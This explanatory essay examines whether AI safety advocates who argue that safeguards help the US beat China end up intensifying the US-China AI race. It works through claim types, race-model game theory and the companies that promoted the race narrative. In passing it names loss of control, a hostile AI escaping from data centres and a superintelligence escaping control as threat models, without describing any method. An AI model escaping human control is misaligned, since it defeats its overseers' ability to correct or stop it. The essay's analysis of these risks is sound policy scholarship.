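# Does promoting AI safety as a way to beat China feed the AI race?

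## The dispute and the terms it uses

Most of the world's strongest AI systems come from American companies, and their closest competitors are Chinese. American politicians and executives often describe this as a race between the two countries. Some people who want safety rules for AI have adopted the same language because they need to persuade an audience that thinks in those terms. They argue that the safeguards they propose will help the United States stay ahead of China, or at least will not slow American progress. Critics think such arguments strengthen the competition that makes AI dangerous.

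In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to report how they protect their unreleased models from theft. Alexander writes that secure data centers make it harder for a hostile AI to escape, and that they "also prevent Chinese spies from hacking their way in." Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took the opposite view of regulation when he announced a Senate hearing on AI in May 2025. In a statement that Arbel and Tokson quote in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations."

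Alexander wants the safeguard and Cruz wants fewer rules, but both base their case on the need to stay ahead of China. Alexander says in a footnote that he accepts the race only for the purposes of the post. The dispute is over whether arguments like Alexander's make arguments like Cruz's easier to win.

In *race dynamics*, each developer or state speeds up and cuts safety effort because it fears a rival will get ahead. The *race narrative* is the story that the US and China are competing for advanced AI and that one of them will win. The narrative could be false even if the dynamics are real. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes roughly this position, arguing that the US-China narrative began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one, and that the actual race is between companies based mostly in the United States. A false narrative can still do damage if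 governments act on it. The damage safety advocates fear most is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems.

### Five kinds of statement

Talk of China covers at least five different claims, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. Both sides tend to treat them as a single claim.

*Security framing* presents AI risk as a threat to national security, with or without naming a rival country. In December 2024 five senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would create an office in the Commerce Department to guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats from advanced models. A press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, presents the bill as a matter of national security. Although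 the bill's name refers to American dominance, much of its content would make sense even if China had no AI industry. A terrorist who designs a pathogen with an AI's help is a threat whichever country leads in AI, and Beijing has little reason to take offence at a test for that danger.

A *reassurance claim* holds that safety rules will not make the United States lose its lead over China. Alexander supports it by estimating what the rules would cost. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, have yearly budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, by his estimate. If OpenAI did similar work for $25 million, it would add roughly a thousandth to the cost of training GPT-6, which he expected to be $25–75 billion. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1%. He allows perhaps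 another 1% for the next round of rules. The United States had about ten times China's computing power, so after losing 2% it could still train a model 9.8 times as big as China's best.

The claim looks fairly harmless when a safeguard has so little effect on the American lead, but less so when the effect could be large. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead, and that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. But Alexander had estimated that the whole tenfold advantage in computing power was worth only one to two years. If he was anywhere near right, the United States could not slow down alone for that long and stay ahead, so Amodei's argument depends heavily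 on the slowdown being coordinated. People who have learned to accept safeguards because they preserve the lead have a ready reason to refuse one that does not.

A *denial claim* is the claim that safety requires keeping chips, know-how or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from China. It is usually made about chips. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. The main instrument is *export controls*, US government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related technology to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that Washington first placed restrictions on particular firms, then extended them to much of the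 semiconductor trade.

More is at stake here than a 1% testing cost. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to 10 times, and legal sales of advanced chips would cut it to about twice. So a denial claim that becomes policy deprives China of computing power, whatever rhetoric accompanies it. If Beijing reacts angrily to a chip ban, that is evidence mainly about the ban and only secondarily about the rhetoric.

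A *leadership claim* is the claim that an American lead is itself a safety measure, because the leader can be careful without falling behind. Alexander has this in mind when he says that the advantage in computing power gives America "breathing room". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of the claim in November 2026 that left out the point about being careful. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

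Arguing for AI leadership helps safety only if the leader eventually uses its lead to take more care. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve US leadership. The lead, which was supposed to give America room for safeguards, became a reason to go without them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which concerns companies rather than countries, Amodei argues that a careful company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is in front, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field."

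The last claim is the *dominance claim*, that the United States must win the AI race outright, whatever else it has to sacrifice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close to stating it in pure form when he ordered AI into a variety of military systems. Arbel and Tokson report him saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, taking out a full page in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Someone who accepts a dominance claim has no reason to accept a safeguard that causes delay. This claim is also the most likely to alarm Beijing, because the people making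 it declare that they intend to beat China and offer it nothing.

In practice, speakers mix these claims. At a House hearing in June 2025, one member promoted a bill to verify the location of advanced chips, then said that the United States must lead the development of AI (U.S. Congress, 2025). The first statement is a denial claim, and the second is most of a leadership claim. If the speech changed anyone's mind, it would be hard to tell which statement was responsible.

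### The critics' charge

The charge against safety advocates who talk this way is a causal one. It has four links, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Advocates' words change what officials or voters believe. For voters, researchers can test this by showing different messages to people at random. Officials are harder, because one would need to know what they thought before the advocates reached them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a focus on China in particular, but the timing alone does not reveal who caused the change. Events compete with words as an explanation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, sees a remarkable shift in what Trump administration officials say about AI since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Nobody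 needed a slogan about China to find that alarming. Influence may also run the other way, with advocates bringing up China because officials already do.

2. The changed beliefs shift US policy towards speed and away from safeguards. The evidence here lies in the texts and fates of bills and executive orders, and in the reasons that decision-makers gave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has already led to a sacrifice of regulation at home. That may well be so, but critics of safety advocates need something more specific. They have to show that the advocates added to the effect of a framing that companies opposed to regulation were using anyway.

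3. China notices, and races harder or cooperates less. The mechanism that critics have in mind is the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. Arbel and Tokson think that race talk can manufacture one. Chinese documents, budgets and conduct in negotiations would all help to settle this, provided the dates are good enough to show who moved first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If that is right, there is still something for careless language to spoil. Recent diplomacy fits the charge less well. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, and within days Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping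 met and agreed, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. One agreement, as described by one side, is thin evidence. It does suggest that rivalry and some cooperation can coexist.

4. The harm exceeds whatever safety the words bought. This calls for a comparison with a world in which advocates argued differently. Someone has to work out which safeguards the China argument won, whether they would have passed without it, and how much speed it added. Critics could be right about everything else and lose on this point. Suppose the argument rescued an important safety law and added very little to a race already under way. Then the advocates chose well.

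Race talk could do harm even if China did not react to it, for example by depriving Americans of a good safety law. Critics need to show a Chinese reaction only for their larger accusation, that safety advocates are helping to drive the United States and China into a race.

### The parties

AI ethics researchers study harms such as bias and the power of technology companies, and they tend to see a national race as a convenient story for firms that dislike regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has similar concerns, though he discusses a commercial race. He questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that the company whose chief executive now wants to slow the race is also the one winning it.

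Arms-control scholars approach the subject through the history of weapons. Rendall and colleagues see two familiar dangers in an AI race: a rival could overtake you, or the competition could end in war. They add loss of control as a new danger.

Safety researchers who favor cooperation also fear losing control of AI, and they want to work on the problem with Chinese counterparts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race rhetoric with Stephen Cave in 2018, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that the race framing crowds out more meaningful policy. Both statements come from a Transformer article that rests largely on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the article is better read as this camp's case than as a neutral account.

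Security-minded safety advocates think an American lead matters, or that national security is the argument politicians will listen to, or both. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, called the Dominance Act the first comprehensive bill on AI's existential risks, as MacKenzie writes in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The Center for AI Policy, another safety group, strongly commended the bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. When the Trump administration moved to dismiss staff at the government's AI Safety Institute and its chip program in early 2025, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that losing them would undermine America's ability to lead in AI. Anthropic also belongs in this group, but it is awkward to place because it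 sells AI and has commercial rivals in China.

AI companies and their investors use the same words against regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI," as quoted in Transformer.

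### Timeline

- 2017: China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposes sweeping export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI, a meeting described in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.
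- 19 December 2024: Five senators introduce the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, whose official title in the U.S. Senate's text (2024) is *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model the same day.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos.
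- May 2026: Trump visits Xi in Beijing, the first of four meetings that CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) lists as likely for the year.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace of AI development. Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).
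- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department further restricts China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centers.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Bessent announces their agreement on military AI the next day.
- Mid-December 2026: Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

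## What models of races predict about hostile language

Theorists have worked most on the third of the four links in the critics' charge, in which one country's hostility makes the other race harder. Many later papers build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model describes rival development teams rather than countries, but it represents hostility as a number, so one can calculate how much a given rise in hostility reduces safety.

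### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't, it causes a disaster for everyone. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30%, however careful the other teams were.

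In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is *enmity*, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Enmity in this sense does not require ill feeling, since a government could be on cordial terms with a rival and still dread living under its technological supremacy. The model leaves out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, although people have talked that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

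Now take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it holds back, the leader wins, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

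s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, which is s = D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, with Δ for the lead, but they describe the follower's reasoning in words, without the algebra.

If the lead is 0.2, a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution, and enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The follower could then overtake with a safety of 0.3, which is worth 0.3 to it, or lose, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The two are equal, so it has no reason to lower its safety to overtake. If enmity doubles to 0.8, losing is worth only 0.1 to the follower, and it will overtake unless the leader cuts its own safety to 0.25. To return to a safety of 0.5, the leader would have to double its lead.

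| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 54% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0% |

People who defend leadership claims can point to D, and their critics can point to e. Since safety depends on the ratio of D to e, the net effect depends on which changes by the larger percentage. If a campaign for chip controls increases the lead by half and enmity by a quarter, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.6, as in the fourth row. If a different campaign increases the lead by a tenth and enmity by a fifth, safety falls to 0.46. A denial claim has a fair chance of raising safety because it can lead to a policy that holds China back. A slogan about winning that changes no policy can affect only e.

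The last row supports the defenders. A leader that is far enough ahead is completely safe, and enmity could rise from 0.4 to 0.5 before it did any harm. However, Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader wants to avoid a disaster and will use its lead to do so. A government that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to give up any of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended building a lead and using part of it for safety, and they object that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of dominance but shown little concern for alignment.

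Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity matters in the calculation above, because the e in D/e comes from a condition on the follower's temptation. If the United States is ahead, the safety of its AI depends on how badly Beijing would take an American victory. Hostile language in Washington would then make American AI less safe only by changing how Beijing sees that outcome.

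That is no longer true when the teams don't know who is ahead. Each team must then weigh a better chance of winning against a greater risk of disaster, and the more it fears the other's victory, the more precautions it will drop. American officials who had come to fear a Chinese victory would take more risks with American AI even if nobody in Beijing heard the hostile language.

### Alarming news about the rival

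Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In a race between two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and two thirds if both teams know both capabilities. A leader that learns it is far ahead can take more precautions, but one that learns a rival is close behind takes fewer, and close races are common. The leader needs a lead of more than 0.5 to be safer than it would have been without the information, and only a quarter of these races have a lead that large.

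In the model, risk is always lowest when neither team knows even its own strength. But when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a great deal, it can be safer for teams to know both teams' strengths than for each to know only its own. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% when teams know both strengths and 78% when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share their knowledge in such cases and to keep it secret when enmity or capability is higher, though they add that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

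Alarming claims about Chinese progress usually amount to a claim that the lead, D, is small. If the claim is false and the leader believes it, it does the same damage as enmity. With enmity at 0.4, a leader that is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead will cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.25.

A true warning is a harder case, because it can help the leader while making disaster more likely. Suppose the leader thinks it is 0.2 ahead but is only 0.1 ahead, and the follower knows this. The leader chooses a safety of 0.5, and the follower overtakes it with just under 0.4, for a 60% chance of disaster. If someone warns the leader in time, it lowers its safety to 0.25 and wins, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. By its own reckoning, the leader is slightly better off (0.25 against 0.24). This reasoning favors reassurance claims like Alexander's. If the United States really has ten times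 China's computing power, the more American officials know about it, the better.

Stafford and colleagues, who combined the logic of arms races and patent races, also found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched, according to Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. They found that investing in safety can backfire by encouraging a competitor to deploy a less mature system sooner.

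### Can words start a race?

In the Armstrong model, somebody always builds the AI, and the only question is how carefully. Governments might instead agree to go slowly or not build it at all, and theorists disagree about which game in game theory describes their situation.

Many advocates of racing describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Both would therefore race regardless of what they believed about each other's plans, so a race narrative could not start a race. In a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt or a coordination game, each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one results depends on what the two sides believe about each other. The idea that race talk could cause a race makes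 most sense in a trust dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, show what separates the two. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can stand in for people at most or all tasks. In their model one of two countries is certain to build it, and each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster and riskier one. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has some chance x, less than a half, of coming first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

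(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If c is larger than this gain, the game is a trust dilemma.

A government with high enmity puts a low value on second place (B). Let A be 10, x be 0.25 and c be 1.5. If second place is worth 6, a country gains 1 by accelerating alone and loses 1.5, so restraint can hold. If the government comes to think that second place is worth only 2, it gains 2 by accelerating, and restraint no longer holds. Only the government's view of losing has to change for this to happen, not AI or the rival. So hostile language could do harm by persuading a government that its rival is about to race, which matters in a trust dilemma, or by turning a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

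Telling a government that AGI is almost here may also do harm. In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Even if a country would gain by accelerating alone, countries can still hold back if steady development benefits them more in the meantime. The sooner they all expect AGI, the less those benefits count, so they have less reason to hold back.

Fear of losing matters less if it is possible for nobody to build the AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, compares winning with a world in which both sides stop and nothing happens. Racing against a rival that has stopped is then worthwhile only if the benefits of winning outweigh the risk of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of doom exceeds 10%, however bad losing would be. RAND's inequality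 gives a different answer because its model assumes that one side always comes second.

Even so, enmity makes restraint more fragile. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the chance of doom is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a government should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If enmity lowers the value of losing to −3, the government has to be at least 62% sure. An agreement would still be possible in this case, but hostile language would increase the trust or inspection it required.

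### Arguments that a race defeats itself

If racing is dangerous enough, even a selfish government should prefer restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue this from a premise held by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed rival that believed this might attack before the project was finished. An AI powerful enough to defeat the world's armies would also be a catastrophe if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it at home could overthrow the democracy it was meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

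In another, more pessimistic example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance of China building it if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that puts its own survival first will go ahead, but it would have held back if it had put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%. Exaggerating Chinese ambitions could thus change the decision without making anyone dislike China more. Katzke and Futerman think inspection could reassure the United States that China is not building superintelligence, since such a project should be easier to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI than most military uses of AI are.

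In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. They argue that racing increases several independent risks of catastrophe, and that spies and saboteurs could prevent the winner from turning its lead into domination. In their revised table, racing alone is worth 3 and mutual racing 1, so a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back.

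The revised numbers give only weak support for restraint, though. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it does better by racing too. Any doubt about the rival therefore makes racing the better choice. So Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need their argument that a country can influence what its rival does. They think a country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary to avoid defeat, or that mutual restraint is hopeless. They call this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy.

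Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated the race narrative as a danger separate from an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict, and looked for other ways to frame AI development that would encourage collaboration. They also acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead. A 2019 commentary in Foreign Affairs went further, arguing that the real danger was belief in a race, which would make every country rush unsafe systems into use, rather than any country falling behind.

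Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to China, which they think may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. They add that a race would make cooperation on safety research harder and encourage secrecy, so the public would hear less about the risks. It would also waste an unusual opportunity. Each country has a selfish reason to share what it learns about alignment, because none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence.

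The argument is weakest when applied to talk about racing, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe what happens when a country actually races. Beijing can learn a good deal about American intentions from a data center or a chip ban. It learns much less from a nonprofit's testimony to a Senate committee, and Chinese officials presumably know that people exaggerate when they lobby. Hostile language could still matter a great deal if it leads to the data center or the ban, but then it does most of its damage through American policy. Critics therefore have to prove that the language changes American policy before they can rely on the claim that China reacts.

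### Spirals and deterrence

International relations scholars call an older version of this problem the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another. Abraham and colleagues, who take the idea from a 1978 paper by the political scientist Robert Jervis, note that the dilemma is especially bad when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI fits this description well, because a model that finds security flaws in your own software so that you can fix them will also find flaws in your rival's.

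Jervis's earlier *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two ways conflicts go wrong. In a *spiral* situation, both states mainly want security, but each arms out of fear and the other takes this as proof of hostility. Firmness makes matters worse, and the remedy is reassurance. In a *deterrence* situation, one state wants to expand. It takes conciliation as weakness and presses on until somebody stops it, so reassurance makes matters worse. The two situations can look the same to a government, which sees a rival arming and has to guess why.

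Much of the dispute over hostile language about China comes from different assumptions about the race. Critics assume a spiral, in which talk of beating China frightens it into racing when it might have held back. Some defenders assume something closer to deterrence. They reply that if Beijing intends to build superintelligence first, it will try to do so regardless of what American safety advocates say. In all the games that Abraham and colleagues study, a country that believes its rival will accelerate does best to accelerate too.

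This reply is correct within its limits, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to refute it. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race no matter what, but they argue that no opponent is certain to. That claim will have to be tested against how China behaves.

But even a determined rival would not automatically justify racing. In RAND's model, the whole cost c applies as soon as one country accelerates, so the second country adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this as an assumption that others might change. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, caution could be justified even when a rival is already racing. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), finds that cooperation may become possible if the model includes dangers that accumulate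 on the way to AGI.

Deterrence need not mean going faster either. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. If this worked, it would slow both sides down, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that it could escalate to missile strikes on data centers, and they are unsure whether it would be wise. This kind of deterrence can work only if governments already believe that superintelligence is either extremely dangerous or decisive, so someone has to tell them what is at stake.

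### What kind of threat is it?

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), studied how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. In *securitisation*, speakers turn a political issue into a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a way of life, and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees. The threat may be real, and the theory concerns what people gain and lose by treating it as an emergency. The three generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about them openly.

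Many safety advocates want exceptional measures because they think ordinary politics is too slow for AI. The obvious emergency measure is to slow AI development if AI itself endangers humanity, but to speed up American development if a China with better AI endangers America. An advocate who uses the threat from China to draw attention to the danger of AI may therefore convince people that there is an emergency, but find that they want to speed up AI development rather than slow it.

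Appeals to humanity also have a weakness. A state can fully understand a danger to humanity and still think that removing it would expose the state to a more likely danger from its rival. Katzke and Futerman make this point in response to the scholar Nathan Sears, whose premise they accept but whose conclusion they reject. Sears argued that a threat to humankind must also be a threat to every nation's survival. He concluded that when states fail to remove such threats, they cast doubt on the realist theory that states put survival first.

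*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models both threats together. Each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model has one parameter for the winner's advantage, which includes hostility and plays much the same role as enmity, and another for how bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence. When governments fear loss of control enough, both pause. When they fear it less and are closely matched, both race. In between, they face a trust dilemma. The leader can also pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races, which should worry anyone who expects a lead to provide time for safety.

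In this model, greater fear of losing control makes a pause easier to reach, and a larger advantage for the winner makes it harder. Roussel and colleagues stress that the governments' perceptions are what count. Security warnings about loss of control or engineered pathogens that name no rival would therefore favor a pause, while claims about dominance would work against it. Telling a Senate committee that superintelligence could kill everyone and that China must not get it first would push in both directions.

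### The missing measurements

None of these papers measures how far safety advocacy moves D or e, so we can't tell from them which effect is stronger. Armstrong and colleagues plot their results over a range of values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely much on their numbers beyond their order. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers but have no such source for hostility between the United States and China.

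D looks easier to measure than e, since people at least count chips. Alexander's figures suggest export controls make a large difference to America's lead in computing power. But nobody knows how to convert a tenfold advantage in computing power into the model's units, where a lead of 1 equals everything a team could gain by abandoning safety. A tenfold advantage could be enough for complete safety or far too small.

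Nearly all of these models also treat a country as a single player with fixed preferences. They therefore leave out the second step in the critics' case, in which people in Washington argue with one another and a company uses the Chinese threat to defeat a safety bill. An American lobbyist can make American AI more dangerous this way even if D and Beijing's enmity stay the same.

In the Armstrong model, an advocate whose campaign adds 1% to the American lead does harm only if it also adds more than 1% to Chinese enmity. Beijing had reasons to fear an American victory before any safety advocate mentioned China, including the chip controls and American support for Taiwan. How much an advocate could add to that fear depends partly on how much race talk there already was and who was responsible for it.

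## Who spread the idea of an AI race with China

How much blame safety advocates deserve for the race narrative depends on who else was spreading it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examined this in *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper on technology companies' part in the US-China race. One of the four also wrote the Transformer article on how Silicon Valley sold the race to Washington, and that article draws heavily on the paper. The paper's evidence is what executives and officials said in hearings, advertisements, essays and submissions to government, and records of who won contracts, gave money and got which job.

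The article's main finding is that companies used the idea of a race to argue for things they had reason to want anyway, above all military contracts and freedom from regulation. But it also names a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AGI and chips. Several of them have close ties to AI safety.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had already argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that later became a book chapter, that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a conclusion Rendall and colleagues quote. In an essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke added that American companies are really racing one another, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification." The phrase "US-associated actors" doesn't tell us how to divide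 the blame, since it covers Palantir, a Senate committee and a safety nonprofit. The claim also has less independent support than the number of publications suggests, because many of them lead back to Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Transformer has a stake in the matter. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks and is funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. Hashim, one of the paper's four authors, edits Transformer. Open Philanthropy is among the organizations the article connects with Biden's chip policy, and a suspicious reader may notice that the headline blames Silicon Valley while the article gives the foundation about a paragraph. The author does disclose the funding, however, and that paragraph lists the foundation's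 grants.

### Companies, contractors and politicians

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when the Chinese government published its plan to become a world leader in AI. Booz Allen, a defense contractor, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that called the contest at least as consequential as the space race. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials the same year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

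In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas like facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. The scandal had nothing to do with superintelligence, and Zuckerberg didn't need an AI safety researcher to suggest this argument. As Rendall and colleagues note, he was still making a version of it in August 2026, when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

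Defense companies had a more direct interest, because they were urging the government to buy what they sold. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The lobbying may not have caused the increase, because generals have their own reasons for wanting AI.

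The story spread quickly. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were warning about it by 2018. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a survey of ethical guidelines for AI, describes an AI race as having "long since established itself" in practice, though less so in public debate.

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must keep advanced chips from China to stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every one, including looser copyright rules for training data. Each company's view of how to win matches its business so closely that it probably chose the policy first and then used the race to justify it, although people can honestly disagree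 about how to win.

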